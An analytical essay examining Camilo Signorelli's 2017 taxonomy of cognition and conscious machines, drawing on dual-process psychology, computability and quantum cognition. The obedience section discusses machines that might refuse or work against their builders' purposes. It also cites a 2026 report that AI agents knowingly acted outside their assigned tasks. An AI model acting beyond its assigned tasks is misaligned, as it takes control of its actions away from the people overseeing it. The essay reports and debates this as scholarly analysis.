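# Camilo Miguel Signorelli on types of cognition and future high-level cognitive machines

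## The four kinds of cognition and where they come from

Camilo Miguel Signorelli studies consciousness using neuroscience and mathematics. His 2021 doctoral thesis on conscious brain networks appears in *Selected publications of Camilo Miguel Signorelli*, a list from UNICOG, the brain-imaging unit near Paris where he has worked. In 2017 he wrote a short paper, *Types of Cognition and Its Implications for Future High-Level Cognitive Machines*, for a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and he put it online that June. He sorts possible machines by the kind of thinking they would do, and concludes that a conscious machine would lose the accuracy, speed and obedience that people want from machines.

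Signorelli took the kinds of cognition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the neuroscientist Chris Frith. Their paper *Dual-process theories and consciousness* (2016) is about a disagreement among psychologists over whether consciousness helps people get things right, and does not discuss machines.

### Does consciousness help or hinder?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, automatic processing (Type 1, or System 1) and slow, controlled processing (Type 2, or System 2). The accounts that draw this contrast form a family called dual-process theories. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, list sixteen pairs of labels that researchers have attached to the two sides, such as implicit and explicit, heuristic and analytic, or unconscious and conscious. It is doubtful that all these pairs mark the same division, because speed, automaticity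 and lack of awareness do not always occur together in experiments. Critics call this the alignment problem. Some leading dual-process theorists do not use consciousness to distinguish the two types. For Evans and Stanovich (2013), Type 1 processing is rapid and autonomous and yields a default response, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. They distinguish Type 2 by its hypothetical thinking and its heavy demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for the task at hand.

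Still, many psychologists have treated fast cognition as unconscious, which raises a puzzle because experiments conflict on whether consciousness helps performance. Skilled athletes perform worse when they attend to their own movements, and people learn some motor skills less well when they reflect on what they are doing. But in research on judgement and decision-making, people who answer quickly or while busy with another task make well-known errors, such as neglecting base rates or shifting their estimates towards an irrelevant number. They often correct themselves when given time for conscious reasoning.

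Shea and Frith think both sets of findings are sound and that the contradiction comes from treating two distinctions as one. The first concerns representations, the items of information that a mind works on, such as a seen word or a remembered price. In their sense, a representation is conscious if the person can report it, reason with it and store it in memory, and if there is something it is like for the person to have it. The second concerns processes, the computations that lead from some representations to others. A process is automatic if it is fast and a second task hardly disturbs it, and deliberate if it is slow and controlled and a second task does disturb it. Psychologists call the burden of the second task cognitive load and use it to tell the two kinds of process apart, though Shea and Frith allow that automatic and deliberate may be the ends of a continuum.

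Crossing the two distinctions gives four boxes, and Shea and Frith fill three:

| | Automatic processing | Deliberate processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-conscious representations** | Type 0 cognition | ? |
| **Conscious representations** | Type 1 cognition | Type 2 cognition |

Type 0 is the new category. Older theories grouped it with Type 1 because both are fast and automatic. But in most textbook examples of Type 1 thinking, the person consciously reads a question and gives an answer, and is unaware only of how they got from one to the other.

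### Types 0, 1 and 2

The clearest case of Type 0 cognition is the control of movement. In reaching experiments, the experimenter shifts the target while the participant's hand is on its way. The hand changes course so quickly that the participant is very probably not yet conscious of the target's new position. If the target jumps during a saccade, a rapid movement of the eyes from one point to another, participants correct for the jump without noticing it. These corrections are close to the mathematical optimum but narrow in scope. In one study that Shea and Frith cite, participants made rapid corrections when the target changed place but not when it changed colour.

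In the hollow-face illusion, conscious and non-conscious representations of the same object conflict. People who look into the hollow side of a mask see a normal face bulging towards them. When asked where small targets on its surface are, they make a conscious judgement that matches the illusion. But when they reach for the targets quickly, the movement is automatic and their hands go to the true location, which is farther away than it looks.

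Shea and Frith describe type 0 cognition as needing little computation at the moment of choice because it relies on extensive earlier learning. In the kind of reinforcement learning they have in mind, a person tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually attaches a value to each action in each situation. Choosing then only requires picking the action with the highest value. Type 0 cognition is of little use to a person with no history of feedback in a domain, and Shea and Frith suppose that it is poor at combining information from domains that the person has not met together before.

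Conscious representation seems to make that easier. When people who are awake hear the sound pattern "aaaaB" again and again, they pick up both a local regularity, that a "B" breaks a run of "a"s, and a global one, that the whole five-sound pattern repeats. Sleepers still react when the local regularity is broken, but not when the global one is. Wider access requires more computation. Updating a few closely related estimates on new evidence is manageable, but updating them in light of everything else a person knows may not be. So the mind takes shortcuts and discards information. In one experiment, participants who had decided that a stimulus lay in one half of a screen effectively discarded what they knew about the probabilities in the other half.

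Type 1 cognition, automatic processing of conscious representations, lives with these shortcuts. The standard illustration is a question from the cognitive reflection test: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20. Let *x* be the price of the ball. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and

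*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The person who says "ten cents" has read the question consciously and is conscious of the answer, but cannot say how one led to the other. In some settings, though, a simple rule of thumb is faster and more accurate than careful reasoning. Byrd, who commented on the scheme in 2017, used people's familiarity with a domain to explain answers to questions like this one that do not fit the usual contrast between intuition and reflection.

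Working through the equation is Type 2 cognition, the deliberate processing of conscious representations. It can handle an unfamiliar problem with little prior learning, but it is slow and effortful. A maze with five left-or-right choices has 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, and people who plan their way through such a problem sometimes rule out whole branches and miss the best route. In Shea and Frith's experimental example, the experimenter flashes a word, say "table", then shows the stem "tab" and asks for any completion other than the flashed word. Participants who saw "table" consciously can answer "taboo", though cognitive load weakens their ability to avoid "table". If a mask kept the word from awareness, participants tend to write "table".

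Shea and Frith claim that consciousness makes these abilities easier, not that it is required for them. Researchers have proposed many functions that require consciousness, but for almost every one there is plausible evidence of the same effect without it. Consciousness helps just as arranging books by subject and author makes them easier to find, though a patient person can find any book on a disordered shelf. Signorelli starts from the stronger claim that people first need to be conscious in order to plan, act with intent and make some complex rational decisions. Nothing in Shea and Frith's taxonomy supports that "need", and a builder of machines who accepted only their weaker claim could expect to get the same abilities by another, perhaps more laborious, route.

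Their evidence for facilitation is also open to dispute. The philosopher Jacob Berger points out in his *Commentary on "Dual-Process Theories and Consciousness"* that participants in the word-stem experiment who never noticed "table" have no reason to intend to avoid it. They might have avoided it too if the experimenter had warned them that the first word to come to mind might be one they had seen without knowing it. On that account, they fail to avoid the word because they lack the intention, and consciousness of the word matters only because it prompts that intention.

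### The fourth box

The question mark in the table stands for deliberate processing of non-conscious representations. Shea and Frith suspect that this box is empty, and they see two possible reasons. Deliberate reasoning may have no input channel of its own and so usually work on whatever consciousness makes widely available, in which case examples would be rare but possible. Or it may be a chain of Type 1 steps in which each intermediate result becomes conscious before the next step begins. In that case, the nature of reasoning would rule out any examples, and cognitive load would disturb reasoning because consciousness can hold only a little at a time.

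Berger doubts that the box is empty and calls its possible contents "type-0.5" cognition. One of his candidates is unconscious thought. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues described several consumer products to participants, then gave some of them a few minutes to think about the choice and distracted the others with a different task. The distracted participants often chose as well as the rest, and arguably sometimes better, as if they had deliberated unconsciously. Berger concedes that the case fits the box badly, since the participants were conscious of the product descriptions and of their final choice. His better candidate is unconscious working memory. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues flashed a striped patch too faintly for participants to see, waited, and then asked which way a second patch was turned relative to it. Participants who reported no awareness of the first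 patch still answered better than chance. Berger expected a second task to disturb this performance, but knew of no experiment that had tried it.

In the discussion below the Brains blog's *Symposium on Shea and Frith*, Shea replied that he did not want to rely much on research into unconscious thought, given doubts about whether it replicates, but he agreed that the effect of load was the crucial question.

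The two candidates have fared differently since. Replication failures had already damaged the case for unconscious thought by the time Berger wrote, and Newell and Shanks (2014) had critically reviewed the advice to think less about complex decisions. Berger replies that the failures concern the *advantage* of unconscious thought over conscious thought, whereas he needs only its existence. This concession weakens his case more than he admits. If distracted participants do no better than people who choose as soon as they have read the descriptions, they may just have formed an impression while reading and kept it, and there is no sign that they thought while distracted. Berger does say that they often equal or beat the immediate deciders, but his case depends on their beating them, and a literature with this record of failed replications is weak support for that.

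Unconscious working memory has held up better, despite early doubts. In *Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018), Berger himself, with Persuh and LaRock, found insufficient evidence for an unconscious store, though they saw independent reasons to think that working memory might operate on things perceived unconsciously. A meta-analysis by Gambarota, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2022), *Unconscious Visual Working Memory*, favoured the effect but found that its size varied considerably with the method. The strongest evidence comes from Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026), who replicated Soto's experiment at several laboratories in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the data were collected, and its lead authors included both Soto and David Shanks, co-author of the critical review. They concluded that working memory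 can operate on unconscious representations. They also found that memory performance rose with perceptual sensitivity, so the effect is not independent of how well people detect the stimulus.

Holding something in memory does not amount to deliberating about it, so Shea's question about load still applies. Several groups have tested how load affects unconscious priming, in which an unseen stimulus speeds or slows the response to the next one. In *Unconscious priming shares a common resource pool with the manipulation subsystem* (2022), participants did one of two memory tasks at the same time. The N-back task, which requires comparing each item with one from a few steps earlier and constantly updating what is held in memory, weakened priming as it grew harder. The Sternberg task, which only requires keeping a set of items in mind, did not have this effect. *Athletes demonstrate an advantage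 in unconscious processing under working-memory load* (2025) reports the same decline under rising load in both athletes and non-athletes when the stimuli were unrelated to sport. In *Task-induced attention load guides and gates unconscious semantic interference* (2020), unseen words interfered with an easy naming task but not with a harder one.

Taken literally, the test means the fourth box is not empty, because some processing of non-conscious representations is sensitive to load. But nobody would call it deliberation when an invisible shape makes a button press a few milliseconds quicker. It is more reasonable to conclude that load is a poor test on its own. In 2017, one participant in the Brains blog discussion made this point, treating sensitivity to load as a symptom of deliberate processing but not as sufficient for it.

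Experiments on control come closer to the ordinary meaning of "deliberate", and their results favour Shea and Frith. In *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* (2022), participants could use unseen items for a goal, but only if they consciously saw the cue indicating which item mattered. Brain recordings indicated that they retained both the target and the distractor when these were unseen, but only the target when they were visible. In a later experiment, *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (2025), unseen cues did not lead participants to move their attention when the expected location turned out to be wrong. Apparently, people can retain unseen information briefly and even act on it, but cannot control what happens to it. If so, Shea and Frith's question mark should stay, though the box is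 still somewhat more likely to be empty than not.

### What Signorelli changed

Signorelli reproduces the table with new headings. He says "contents" where Shea and Frith say "representations", which makes no difference. The columns are another matter:

| | Non-conscious processing | Conscious processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-conscious contents** | Type 0 cognition | Type ∞ cognition |
| **Conscious contents** | Type 1 cognition | Type 2 cognition |

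He also writes that Shea and Frith "define four cognitive categories", but they define three and leave a question mark for the fourth. He calls the fourth Type ∞, using his own symbol, and describes it as non-conscious content with a conscious process. He adds the phrase "Supra Reasoning information" without explaining it, then acknowledges that Shea and Frith did not define the category further because they were unsure whether it could exist.

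The new headings probably come from the vocabulary he uses earlier in the paper. Following the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, he separates conscious states, the contents of consciousness, and conscious processing, meaning the operations performed on those contents. The substitution matters little for three of the boxes, because people are typically unaware of how they reached a Type 1 answer and can typically report the steps of Type 2 reasoning. In those boxes, "automatic" and "non-conscious" describe mostly the same cases, as do "deliberate" and "conscious".

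Shea's and Signorelli's fourth boxes differ. Shea insisted in the Brains discussion that the contrast between conscious and non-conscious applies to representations and not directly to processes. His fourth box would hold a person who reasons, slowly and under control, about something they are unaware of. That may never happen, but it is clear what it would be, and experimenters can look for it by masking a stimulus and adding a second task. Signorelli's box would hold someone who is conscious of the reasoning but of nothing the reasoning is about. For example, a person doing the bat-and-ball sum would be aware of subtracting and halving, but not of any price, any number, or the answer.

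It is hard to say what such awareness would consist of. If a process is a sequence of representations and none of them is conscious, the process contains nothing to be conscious of. The person could have a further representation of the process itself, such as "I am now subtracting", but that would be a conscious content, and Type ∞ is supposed to have none. The most charitable reading is that "contents" means only the subject matter of the task, so that a Type ∞ system would monitor its own operations without awareness of what they operate on. This is at least coherent, and it is closer to Signorelli's 2018 paper, *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, where he redefines the types by awareness and self-reference. He does not restrict "contents" this way in the 2017 paper, though he goes on to assign a machine to Type ∞.

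The change also means that the evidence no longer bears on Type ∞. Load and control experiments can help show whether a process is deliberate, but not whether anyone is conscious of it. Even if the 2026 replication had shown full-blown reasoning about unseen patches, it would have provided an example of Shea and Frith's category but not of Signorelli's.

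## Four kinds of machine and the claimed price of consciousness

Signorelli assigns one kind of machine to each of the four boxes in his table. Three of the four would be conscious in some way, and he doubts people would have much use for them.

The *Machine-Machine* has Type 0 cognition and is not conscious of anything. Signorelli's examples are the robots of 2017, which he says have a high learning curve. Such a machine would be as fast and precise as a practised movement. He mentions no loss for this machine, though it would presumably share the narrowness of Type 0 cognition.

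The *Conscious Machine* has Type 1 cognition. It is conscious of its contents but not of the process that leads from one to the next. It can draw on a wide range of information at once, but is less accurate as a result. Signorelli gives no existing machine as an example, only people answering trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball. A computer that felt sure the ball cost ten cents would be, in his phrase, "a machine without being a machine".

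The *Super Machine*, with Type 2 cognition, is conscious of both its contents and its own processing. It can control the accuracy of its reasoning, so it would get the price of the ball right, but it needs more time than the Conscious Machine. A robot of this kind would also move less precisely, because deliberate thought disturbs automatic movement. It would have its own intentions. Signorelli compares it to a new biological species, and again has no example of such a machine.

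The *Subjective Machine* has Type ∞ cognition, which means it is conscious of each computation but not of what the computations are about. It could control its processing, but it would find no meaning in the results and feel no emotion. Signorelli suspects that present machines are developing in this direction without passing through Types 1 and 2. He cites as a possible early case robots that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tested for self-consciousness in 2015. One robot heard its own voice and inferred that the experimenters had not muted it. This is an odd example of consciousness without contents, since a robot that was conscious of anything in the test would presumably be conscious of the voice. Signorelli fears that a Subjective Machine might not understand people and might even work against their purposes.

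In its strongest form, Signorelli's conclusion is that every way of making a machine conscious sacrifices something people build machines for. A conscious machine will either reason badly or reason well but slowly, and in both cases it will not reliably obey, so it would be useful only if it chose to cooperate. If he is right, people who want a tool have no reason to build a conscious machine.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

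1. Brain cells do more than fire or stay silent, so a binary code is not enough to capture what the brain does.
2. Gödel and Turing showed that no algorithm solves every problem, which suggests that algorithms alone cannot make a machine conscious.
3. Human judgement breaks the rules of classical probability, so a conscious machine needs a new kind of computation, perhaps quantum.
4. Conscious perception takes 200 to 400 milliseconds, against about 40 for low-level processing, so consciousness costs time.
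5. A machine that integrates information consciously therefore loses accuracy, or keeps it only by taking longer.
6. No algorithm can control how consciousness emerges, so nobody can control a conscious machine.

The first three steps concern how to build a conscious machine, and the rest concern what the machine would lose by being conscious. Those losses could be real even if an ordinary computer could be conscious, except that the claim about control depends on the claim about algorithms.

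### Spikes and bits

Signorelli collects findings that do not fit a common simplification, in which the neuron is the brain's only unit of information and its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends, are a code of ones and zeros. Electrical signals also pass between neurons and other brain cells called astrocytes. Chemicals called neuromodulators can reconfigure a circuit within minutes or hours, and some trigger spikes when experimenters apply them to a neuron's output fibre. Spikes can also travel backwards into the branches where a neuron receives its input.

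All this is evidence against the simplified picture of the brain, in which one and zero are the two states of a neuron. It does not bear on computers, which are binary in a different sense. They use ones and zeros as digits for writing numbers, and the numbers can represent anything that varies by degrees, such as a voltage or a concentration of dopamine. Eight bits distinguish 256 levels, and 32 bits more than four billion. Programmers routinely simulate graded electrical and chemical processes this way. A richer brain code gives them more to calculate, perhaps far more, but bits can still express it.

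In his next paper, *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, Signorelli (2017) compares the brain to a drum, which responds to a blow by vibrating in a pattern, not by performing a formal calculation. Yet engineers compute the vibrations of drums on digital machines. One could still object that a simulated drum makes no sound, and that a simulated brain would likewise have no experience. This objection is serious, but it needs an argument about what simulation leaves out, and findings about astrocytes do not provide one.

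### What Gödel and Turing proved

Signorelli credits Gödel and Turing jointly with "the theorem of incompleteness", but they proved different things. Gödel's 1931 result concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for which a machine could check every proof. In the usual modern form of his theorem, any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic has an arithmetical statement that cannot be proved or refuted within it.

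The best-known form of Alan Turing's result, published in 1937, is that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program *H* could do this. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes any program *p* and uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when run on its own text. *D* runs forever if *p* would stop, and stops if *p* would run forever. When run on its own text, *D* would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

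These results limit what algorithms can do. To reach a conclusion about consciousness, Signorelli must also assume that conscious beings can do something no algorithm can, and that they can do it because they are conscious. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued for the first assumption, though Signorelli cites neither. They hold that, for any formal system, a human mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and a mathematician has no guaranteed way of seeing that a system complicated enough to describe her own reasoning is consistent. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true.

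The premise about consciousness is even weaker. Signorelli himself cites work on the origins of consciousness in insects, and in his next paper he reports the case for minimal subjective experience in them. If a bee has experiences, then having them does not depend on outdoing algorithms in arithmetic. He adds that physiological and psychological data also seem to rule out a purely algorithmic conscious machine, but he gives only a reference. Algorithms may still not be enough for consciousness, but the theorems give no reason to think so.

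### Quantum probability on ordinary computers

Neuroscientists can describe populations of neurons as good classical estimators of what is happening in the world. Signorelli finds it puzzling that people, who think with those neurons, make judgements that classical probability forbids. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives an example from a Gallup poll of September 1997. When interviewers asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. When they asked about Gore first, 68% called Gore honest and 57% called Clinton honest. In classical probability, "A and B" is as likely as "B and A", so a model in which respondents simply report fixed opinions cannot produce this shift.

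One of Signorelli's own sources, Pothos and Busemeyer, in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, explains such effects with the probability theory that physicists developed for quantum mechanics. In the simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow, each possible answer is a direction, and the probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that direction. Suppose the arrow points exactly at "yes" to question A, and "yes" to question B lies 45 degrees away:

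- A first: P(yes to A, then yes to B) = 1 × cos² 45° = 1/2.
- B first: P(yes to B, then yes to A) = cos² 45° × cos² 45° = 1/4.

The order matters, and working this out doesn't require a quantum computer. Pothos and Busemeyer offer a mathematical framework and call themselves "agnostic" about quantum physics in the brain. According to *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (2023), researchers in the field did without quantum hardware for decades because it was impractical.

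Wang (2019), in *Simulating Cognition with Quantum Computers*, takes the opposite view. He argues that human cognition involves structures that classical computers can't handle, such as non-commutativity, where the order of operations changes the result. But order also matters in matrix multiplication, which ordinary computers do constantly. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have made a separate proposal, that the brain itself is a quantum computer. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) gives the standard objection, that quantum coherence in the brain disappears far too quickly to support useful computation. Quantum hardware would not get around Turing's theorem either. It can speed up some calculations, but an ordinary computer can reproduce them slowly, so neither can solve a problem that has no algorithmic solution.

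There is a better argument that the data require at least quantum *mathematics*. The standard quantum model predicts, with no adjustable numbers, that a person's two answers are equally likely to disagree whichever question comes first. In the Clinton–Gore poll the probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225, and Kang reports that the equality holds closely across 72 datasets. But Kang also shows that it holds exactly for a classical respondent who repeats the first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers the second question afresh, so the equality alone does not show that quantum mathematics is needed. People probably don't answer this way, because human data contradict another prediction of this kind of model. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove a more general result: essentially any data from questions asked in sequence fit some classical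 model, provided that answering a question can change the respondent's state.

Tull and Ozawa leave one route open, through Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly pairs of answers can correlate if each half of the pair arises separately by classical rules. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) reports violations of these limits. In an earlier experiment, 81 people chose among combinations such as "the horse growls" and "the bear whinnies", and their choices gave a value of 2.42, above the limit of 2. ChatGPT and Gemini also exceeded the limit, reaching 4 in a guided conversation and values closer to the human result over 81 repetitions. Kang calls the interpretation debated. There is some reason for doubt, because each participant picks a whole combination at once and nothing keeps its halves separate.

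Signorelli's inference fails even if Aerts and colleagues are right, because ChatGPT and Gemini run on ordinary digital hardware. So does GPT-4, whose probability estimates break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). For instance, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should always be zero, but it systematically differs from zero in estimates by both people and GPT-4. Signorelli thought that one had to explain how non-classical judgement emerges from classical networks before thinking about conscious machines. Such judgement evidently can emerge from classical networks in systems that are not known to be conscious.

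### Forty milliseconds against four hundred

In the timing argument, conscious perception takes five to ten times as long as low-level processing (200 / 40 = 5 and 400 / 40 = 10). In his next paper, Signorelli describes this as a decrease of 500% to 1,000%, which cannot be literally right because speed cannot fall by more than 100%. A process that takes five to ten times as long is 80% to 90% slower.

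The two numbers probably don't belong in one fraction. Signorelli cites *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) for the contrast between a fast stage and a slow one. In that paper, 40 milliseconds is roughly the gap within which two discs flashed one after the other seem to appear simultaneously, not the duration of a process. The 400 milliseconds comes from an experiment in which two line patterns, shown for 60 milliseconds altogether, fused into one in the viewer's experience. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain could still change which pattern dominated up to 400 milliseconds after they appeared, so the brain was still combining them unconsciously. In the model that Herzog and colleagues propose, a long unconscious stage ends in a conscious percept at a single moment. Signorelli adopts this model but treats the unconscious stage as the fast one.

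He could find better support in the global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. According to a statement of the theory quoted in *Time consciousness*, the first 200 to 300 milliseconds of processing are non-conscious, and non-conscious perception is much faster than conscious perception. But the timing of consciousness is not settled. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) write in *Building perception block by block* that researchers still debate whether perception is continuous or comes in discrete moments.

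If consciousness slows the brain down tenfold, the same ratio might hold in other hardware, but faster parts would shorten the delay. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. If conscious processing takes ten times as many steps, a machine with parts a thousand times faster than neurons would finish in 0.4 milliseconds what takes a person 400. It would be slower than its non-conscious counterpart but still a hundred times faster than the 40 milliseconds that Signorelli allows for human low-level processing. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* describes a computer program built on the two-stage model, in which "memory boxes" collect visual features until a time window closes. The program is not evidence of machine consciousness, but its design does not tie the window to the speed of neurons.

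Signorelli could reply that consciousness depends on the brain's own rhythms and that speeding them up would destroy it. His later theory, that consciousness is a kind of interference between networks, lends some support to this reply. In the 2017 symposium paper he only mentions the idea.

### Does consciousness cost accuracy?

Signorelli moves directly from the claim that conscious integration takes time to the conclusion that "this is why the accuracy is lost". Herzog and colleagues give a reason to expect the reverse, that a process can take longer because it is getting the answer right. The flat image on the retina is consistent with indefinitely many three-dimensional scenes, and the brain needs time to settle on the most plausible one.

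Shea and Frith offer Signorelli a better argument, since the shortcuts that come with wide access to information can reduce accuracy. They also report that conscious processing loses detail. An ambiguous word presented unconsciously primes both its meanings, whereas one seen consciously primes only the meaning that fits the context. Similarly, people's reported confidence predicts their accuracy only moderately well, though neural signals of confidence can predict it closely. But Shea and Frith also find that deliberate reasoning corrects some errors, and that people can report its steps, which lets them share expertise and solve problems together that each would get wrong alone. Consciousness therefore hinders some tasks and helps with others, which falls well short of supporting Signorelli's general law that conscious machines are inaccurate. By his own account, the Super Machine can be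 accurate if it takes its time.

A builder might also avoid the problem altogether by having a conscious machine hand its sums to a non-conscious part, as a person who needs an exact product uses a calculator. In people, deliberate thought and skilled movement compete for one brain, but a machine could run them on separate processors. The machine would have to recognize when it needed help. This is difficult for Type 1 cognition, since somebody who feels sure of the wrong answer "ten cents" does not reach for a calculator. The builder could avoid this difficulty by sending every sum to the non-conscious part automatically.

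### Does consciousness cost obedience?

In his argument about obedience, Signorelli writes that no algorithm can control how consciousness emerges and "we will not be able to control it", and then that the machine can do whatever it wants. The first claim is about the emergence of consciousness, and the second is about the machine's behaviour. To connect them, he needs the premise that nobody can direct a conscious being without controlling how it came to be conscious. That premise is false, because trainers teach dogs to sit without controlling how consciousness arises in them.

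Signorelli also writes that the Super Machine would have both the power and the intention to do as it likes. But its power would depend on what its builders connected it to, and its intentions on how it acquired them. If training made it want to help, it would fall under his own exception for machines that want to collaborate, and he gives no reason to think this exception would be rare. His argument supports only the weaker claim that a system with its own intentions can refuse, so nobody can guarantee its obedience. Such a system could still be useful, just as employees are useful even though they can refuse.

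A machine's lack of consciousness doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its assigned tasks either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that AI agents had knowingly acted outside their assigned tasks. These agents are not known to be conscious.

In people, consciousness also seems to help with following instructions. Shea and Frith describe an experiment in which participants were told that certain stimuli would bring an electric shock. The warning produced fear only when participants consciously saw the stimuli, though repeated shocks could condition them to fear stimuli they did not consciously see. Shea and Frith conclude that Type 0 cognition seems unable to use instructed rules. Machines may well not follow the human pattern, but Signorelli derives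 his four from it. If they did follow it, the Machine-Machine would be the worst of the four at following a new instruction.

### Requirements and measurements

For anyone who wants to build a machine with Type 1 or Type 2 cognition, Signorelli lists four requirements:

1. a new, non-binary principle of coding;
2. computation that is not deterministic;
3. two systems for integrating information, with a non-classical one emerging from a classical one;
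4. enough computing power to support both systems.

He suggests quantum computation as one way to meet these requirements. Non-binary coding is unnecessary if bits can represent graded quantities. He weakens his case on determinism in his next paper, where he concedes that non-deterministic computation generally reduces to the deterministic kind. The idea of two systems is more interesting, but if incoherent probability judgements are the mark of the non-classical system, chatbots may already have one, and that would not show that they are conscious. In the same later paper, he argues that consciousness is not a matter of computing power, since the cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's cells but plays no important part in conscious perception.

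Signorelli calls the whole argument a hypothesis and proposes measuring how far computational efficiency falls when processing is conscious and how much time the conscious processes take. He also wants to state his propositions mathematically. An experimenter can approach these measurements in people by masking a stimulus on some trials and leaving it visible on others while keeping the task the same. The equivalent for machines would require two systems with the same hardware and task, one conscious and one not, and a way to tell which was conscious.

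## From the taxonomy to the 2018 argument about conscious computers

In June 2017, Signorelli posted online both the symposium paper and *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2018. In October 2018, he expanded the latter into a journal article, *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* The IEEE paper and the journal article both keep the four types of cognition, the four machines, and the claim that a conscious machine loses accuracy, speed and obedience.

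The 2018 argument adds the question of whether computers could surpass people. Signorelli argues that being human includes feeling, dancing and creating as well as calculating, so a machine that beats people only at calculation has not surpassed them. To match them in everything else, it would have to be conscious, and then it would have the limits consciousness imposes on people.

### Awareness and self-reference

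In the preprint, Signorelli still sorts the types by whether contents and processing are conscious, but in the journal article he sorts them by two abilities. *Awareness* means being conscious of something, inside or outside the body. *Self-reference* means monitoring that awareness, as when people know that they have forgotten a name. He also replaces "contents" with "neural objects" to avoid picturing consciousness as a container.

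| | Without self-reference | With self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Without awareness** | Type 0: motor control, priming, picking up the meaning of single words | Type ∞: no biological example |
| **With awareness** | Type 1: quick wrong answers, mental imagery, emotion, seeing colour, feeling pain | Type 2: reasoning, self-reflection, confidence, noticing one's own errors |

Shea and Frith defined Type 2 as slow, controlled reasoning about conscious material, whereas the 2018 definition centres on self-knowledge. Someone who blurts out "ten cents" and immediately senses a mistake is monitoring their own thinking, but not slowly or deliberately. Shea and Frith would call this Type 1, but it looks like Type 2 on the 2018 definition. Shea and Frith's evidence about cognitive load therefore does not carry over to the new scheme.

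Following the biologist Francisco Varela, Signorelli also requires self-reference to arise from the system's own interactions. Having one part of a system supervise another, as when a program tracks its own error rate, is not enough. This requirement makes Type 2 hard to detect in a machine, since a program with ordinary supervision could report its confidence just as well.

### Interference as the price of consciousness

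The symposium paper asserted that consciousness costs accuracy but offered little explanation of how. The preprint supplies a mechanism, which the 2018 article divides into four "consciousness interaction hypotheses":

1. The brain consists of several "principal layers", each of them a network of networks.
2. Each layer can work on its own problem independently, using its own oscillations.
3. When two layers are active together, they interfere with each other's work.
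4. Consciousness arises from this interference.

Signorelli's example is solving an equation while cycling or dancing, which he thinks is practically impossible. On his account, one layer works on the equation and another on the movement. Each would do better alone, and their mutual disturbance makes the person conscious. If one layer became so dominant that it drove the others, the exchange between them would stop, and so would consciousness.

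This is an improvement on the first paper. If, as Signorelli writes in the preprint, "their interference is the consciousness", nobody can remove the interference and keep the consciousness. If the loss of accuracy were only a side effect of consciousness, better engineering might remove it.

Even so, a separate calculator and faster parts would reduce the loss of performance. The hypotheses require interference only between two layers. Signorelli also allows that a machine made of other materials could be conscious if it reproduced the brain's plasticity and oscillations, and he gives no reason why the oscillations could not be faster.

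Signorelli cites several experiments that the hypotheses might help to explain. A magnetic pulse sent into the brain triggers activity that spreads widely when the person is awake but stays local in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In a study of face recognition, brain areas fell into synchrony about 250 milliseconds after participants saw a face they recognised, and again at about 720 milliseconds, when they responded. In between, the areas were less synchronised than before the face appeared. He suggests that the layers were disrupting each other's rhythms.

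That is possible, but the hypotheses do not predict the size or timing of such a dip. He also allows interference to either add or subtract activity, so a rise in synchrony might have fit the hypotheses equally well. He calls them a "proof of concept" and concedes that they do not yet explain why consciousness exists.

### Twenty petaFLOPS

There is a more ordinary explanation of why people struggle to do algebra on a bicycle, which is that both tasks need the same limited resource. Signorelli rejects it because he thinks computing capacity plays no crucial role in conscious perception. In support, he gives a rough estimate of the brain's capacity:

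100 billion cells × 200 firings per second × 1,000 connections per cell

= 10¹¹ × (2 × 10²) × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second.

If each signal counts as one arithmetical operation, the brain performs 20 petaFLOPS, or 20 million billion operations per second. Without the cerebellum, which holds 80% of brain cells, it would perform only about 4 petaFLOPS. The Sunway TaihuLight, the supercomputer Signorelli uses for comparison, reached 93 petaFLOPS, about 4.7 times the figure for the whole brain, but hardly anyone would say it was aware.

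If these figures are right and the supercomputer was not conscious, then capacity alone is not enough for consciousness. But a conscious system might still need a large capacity, and the same supercomputer might be conscious if it ran a different program.

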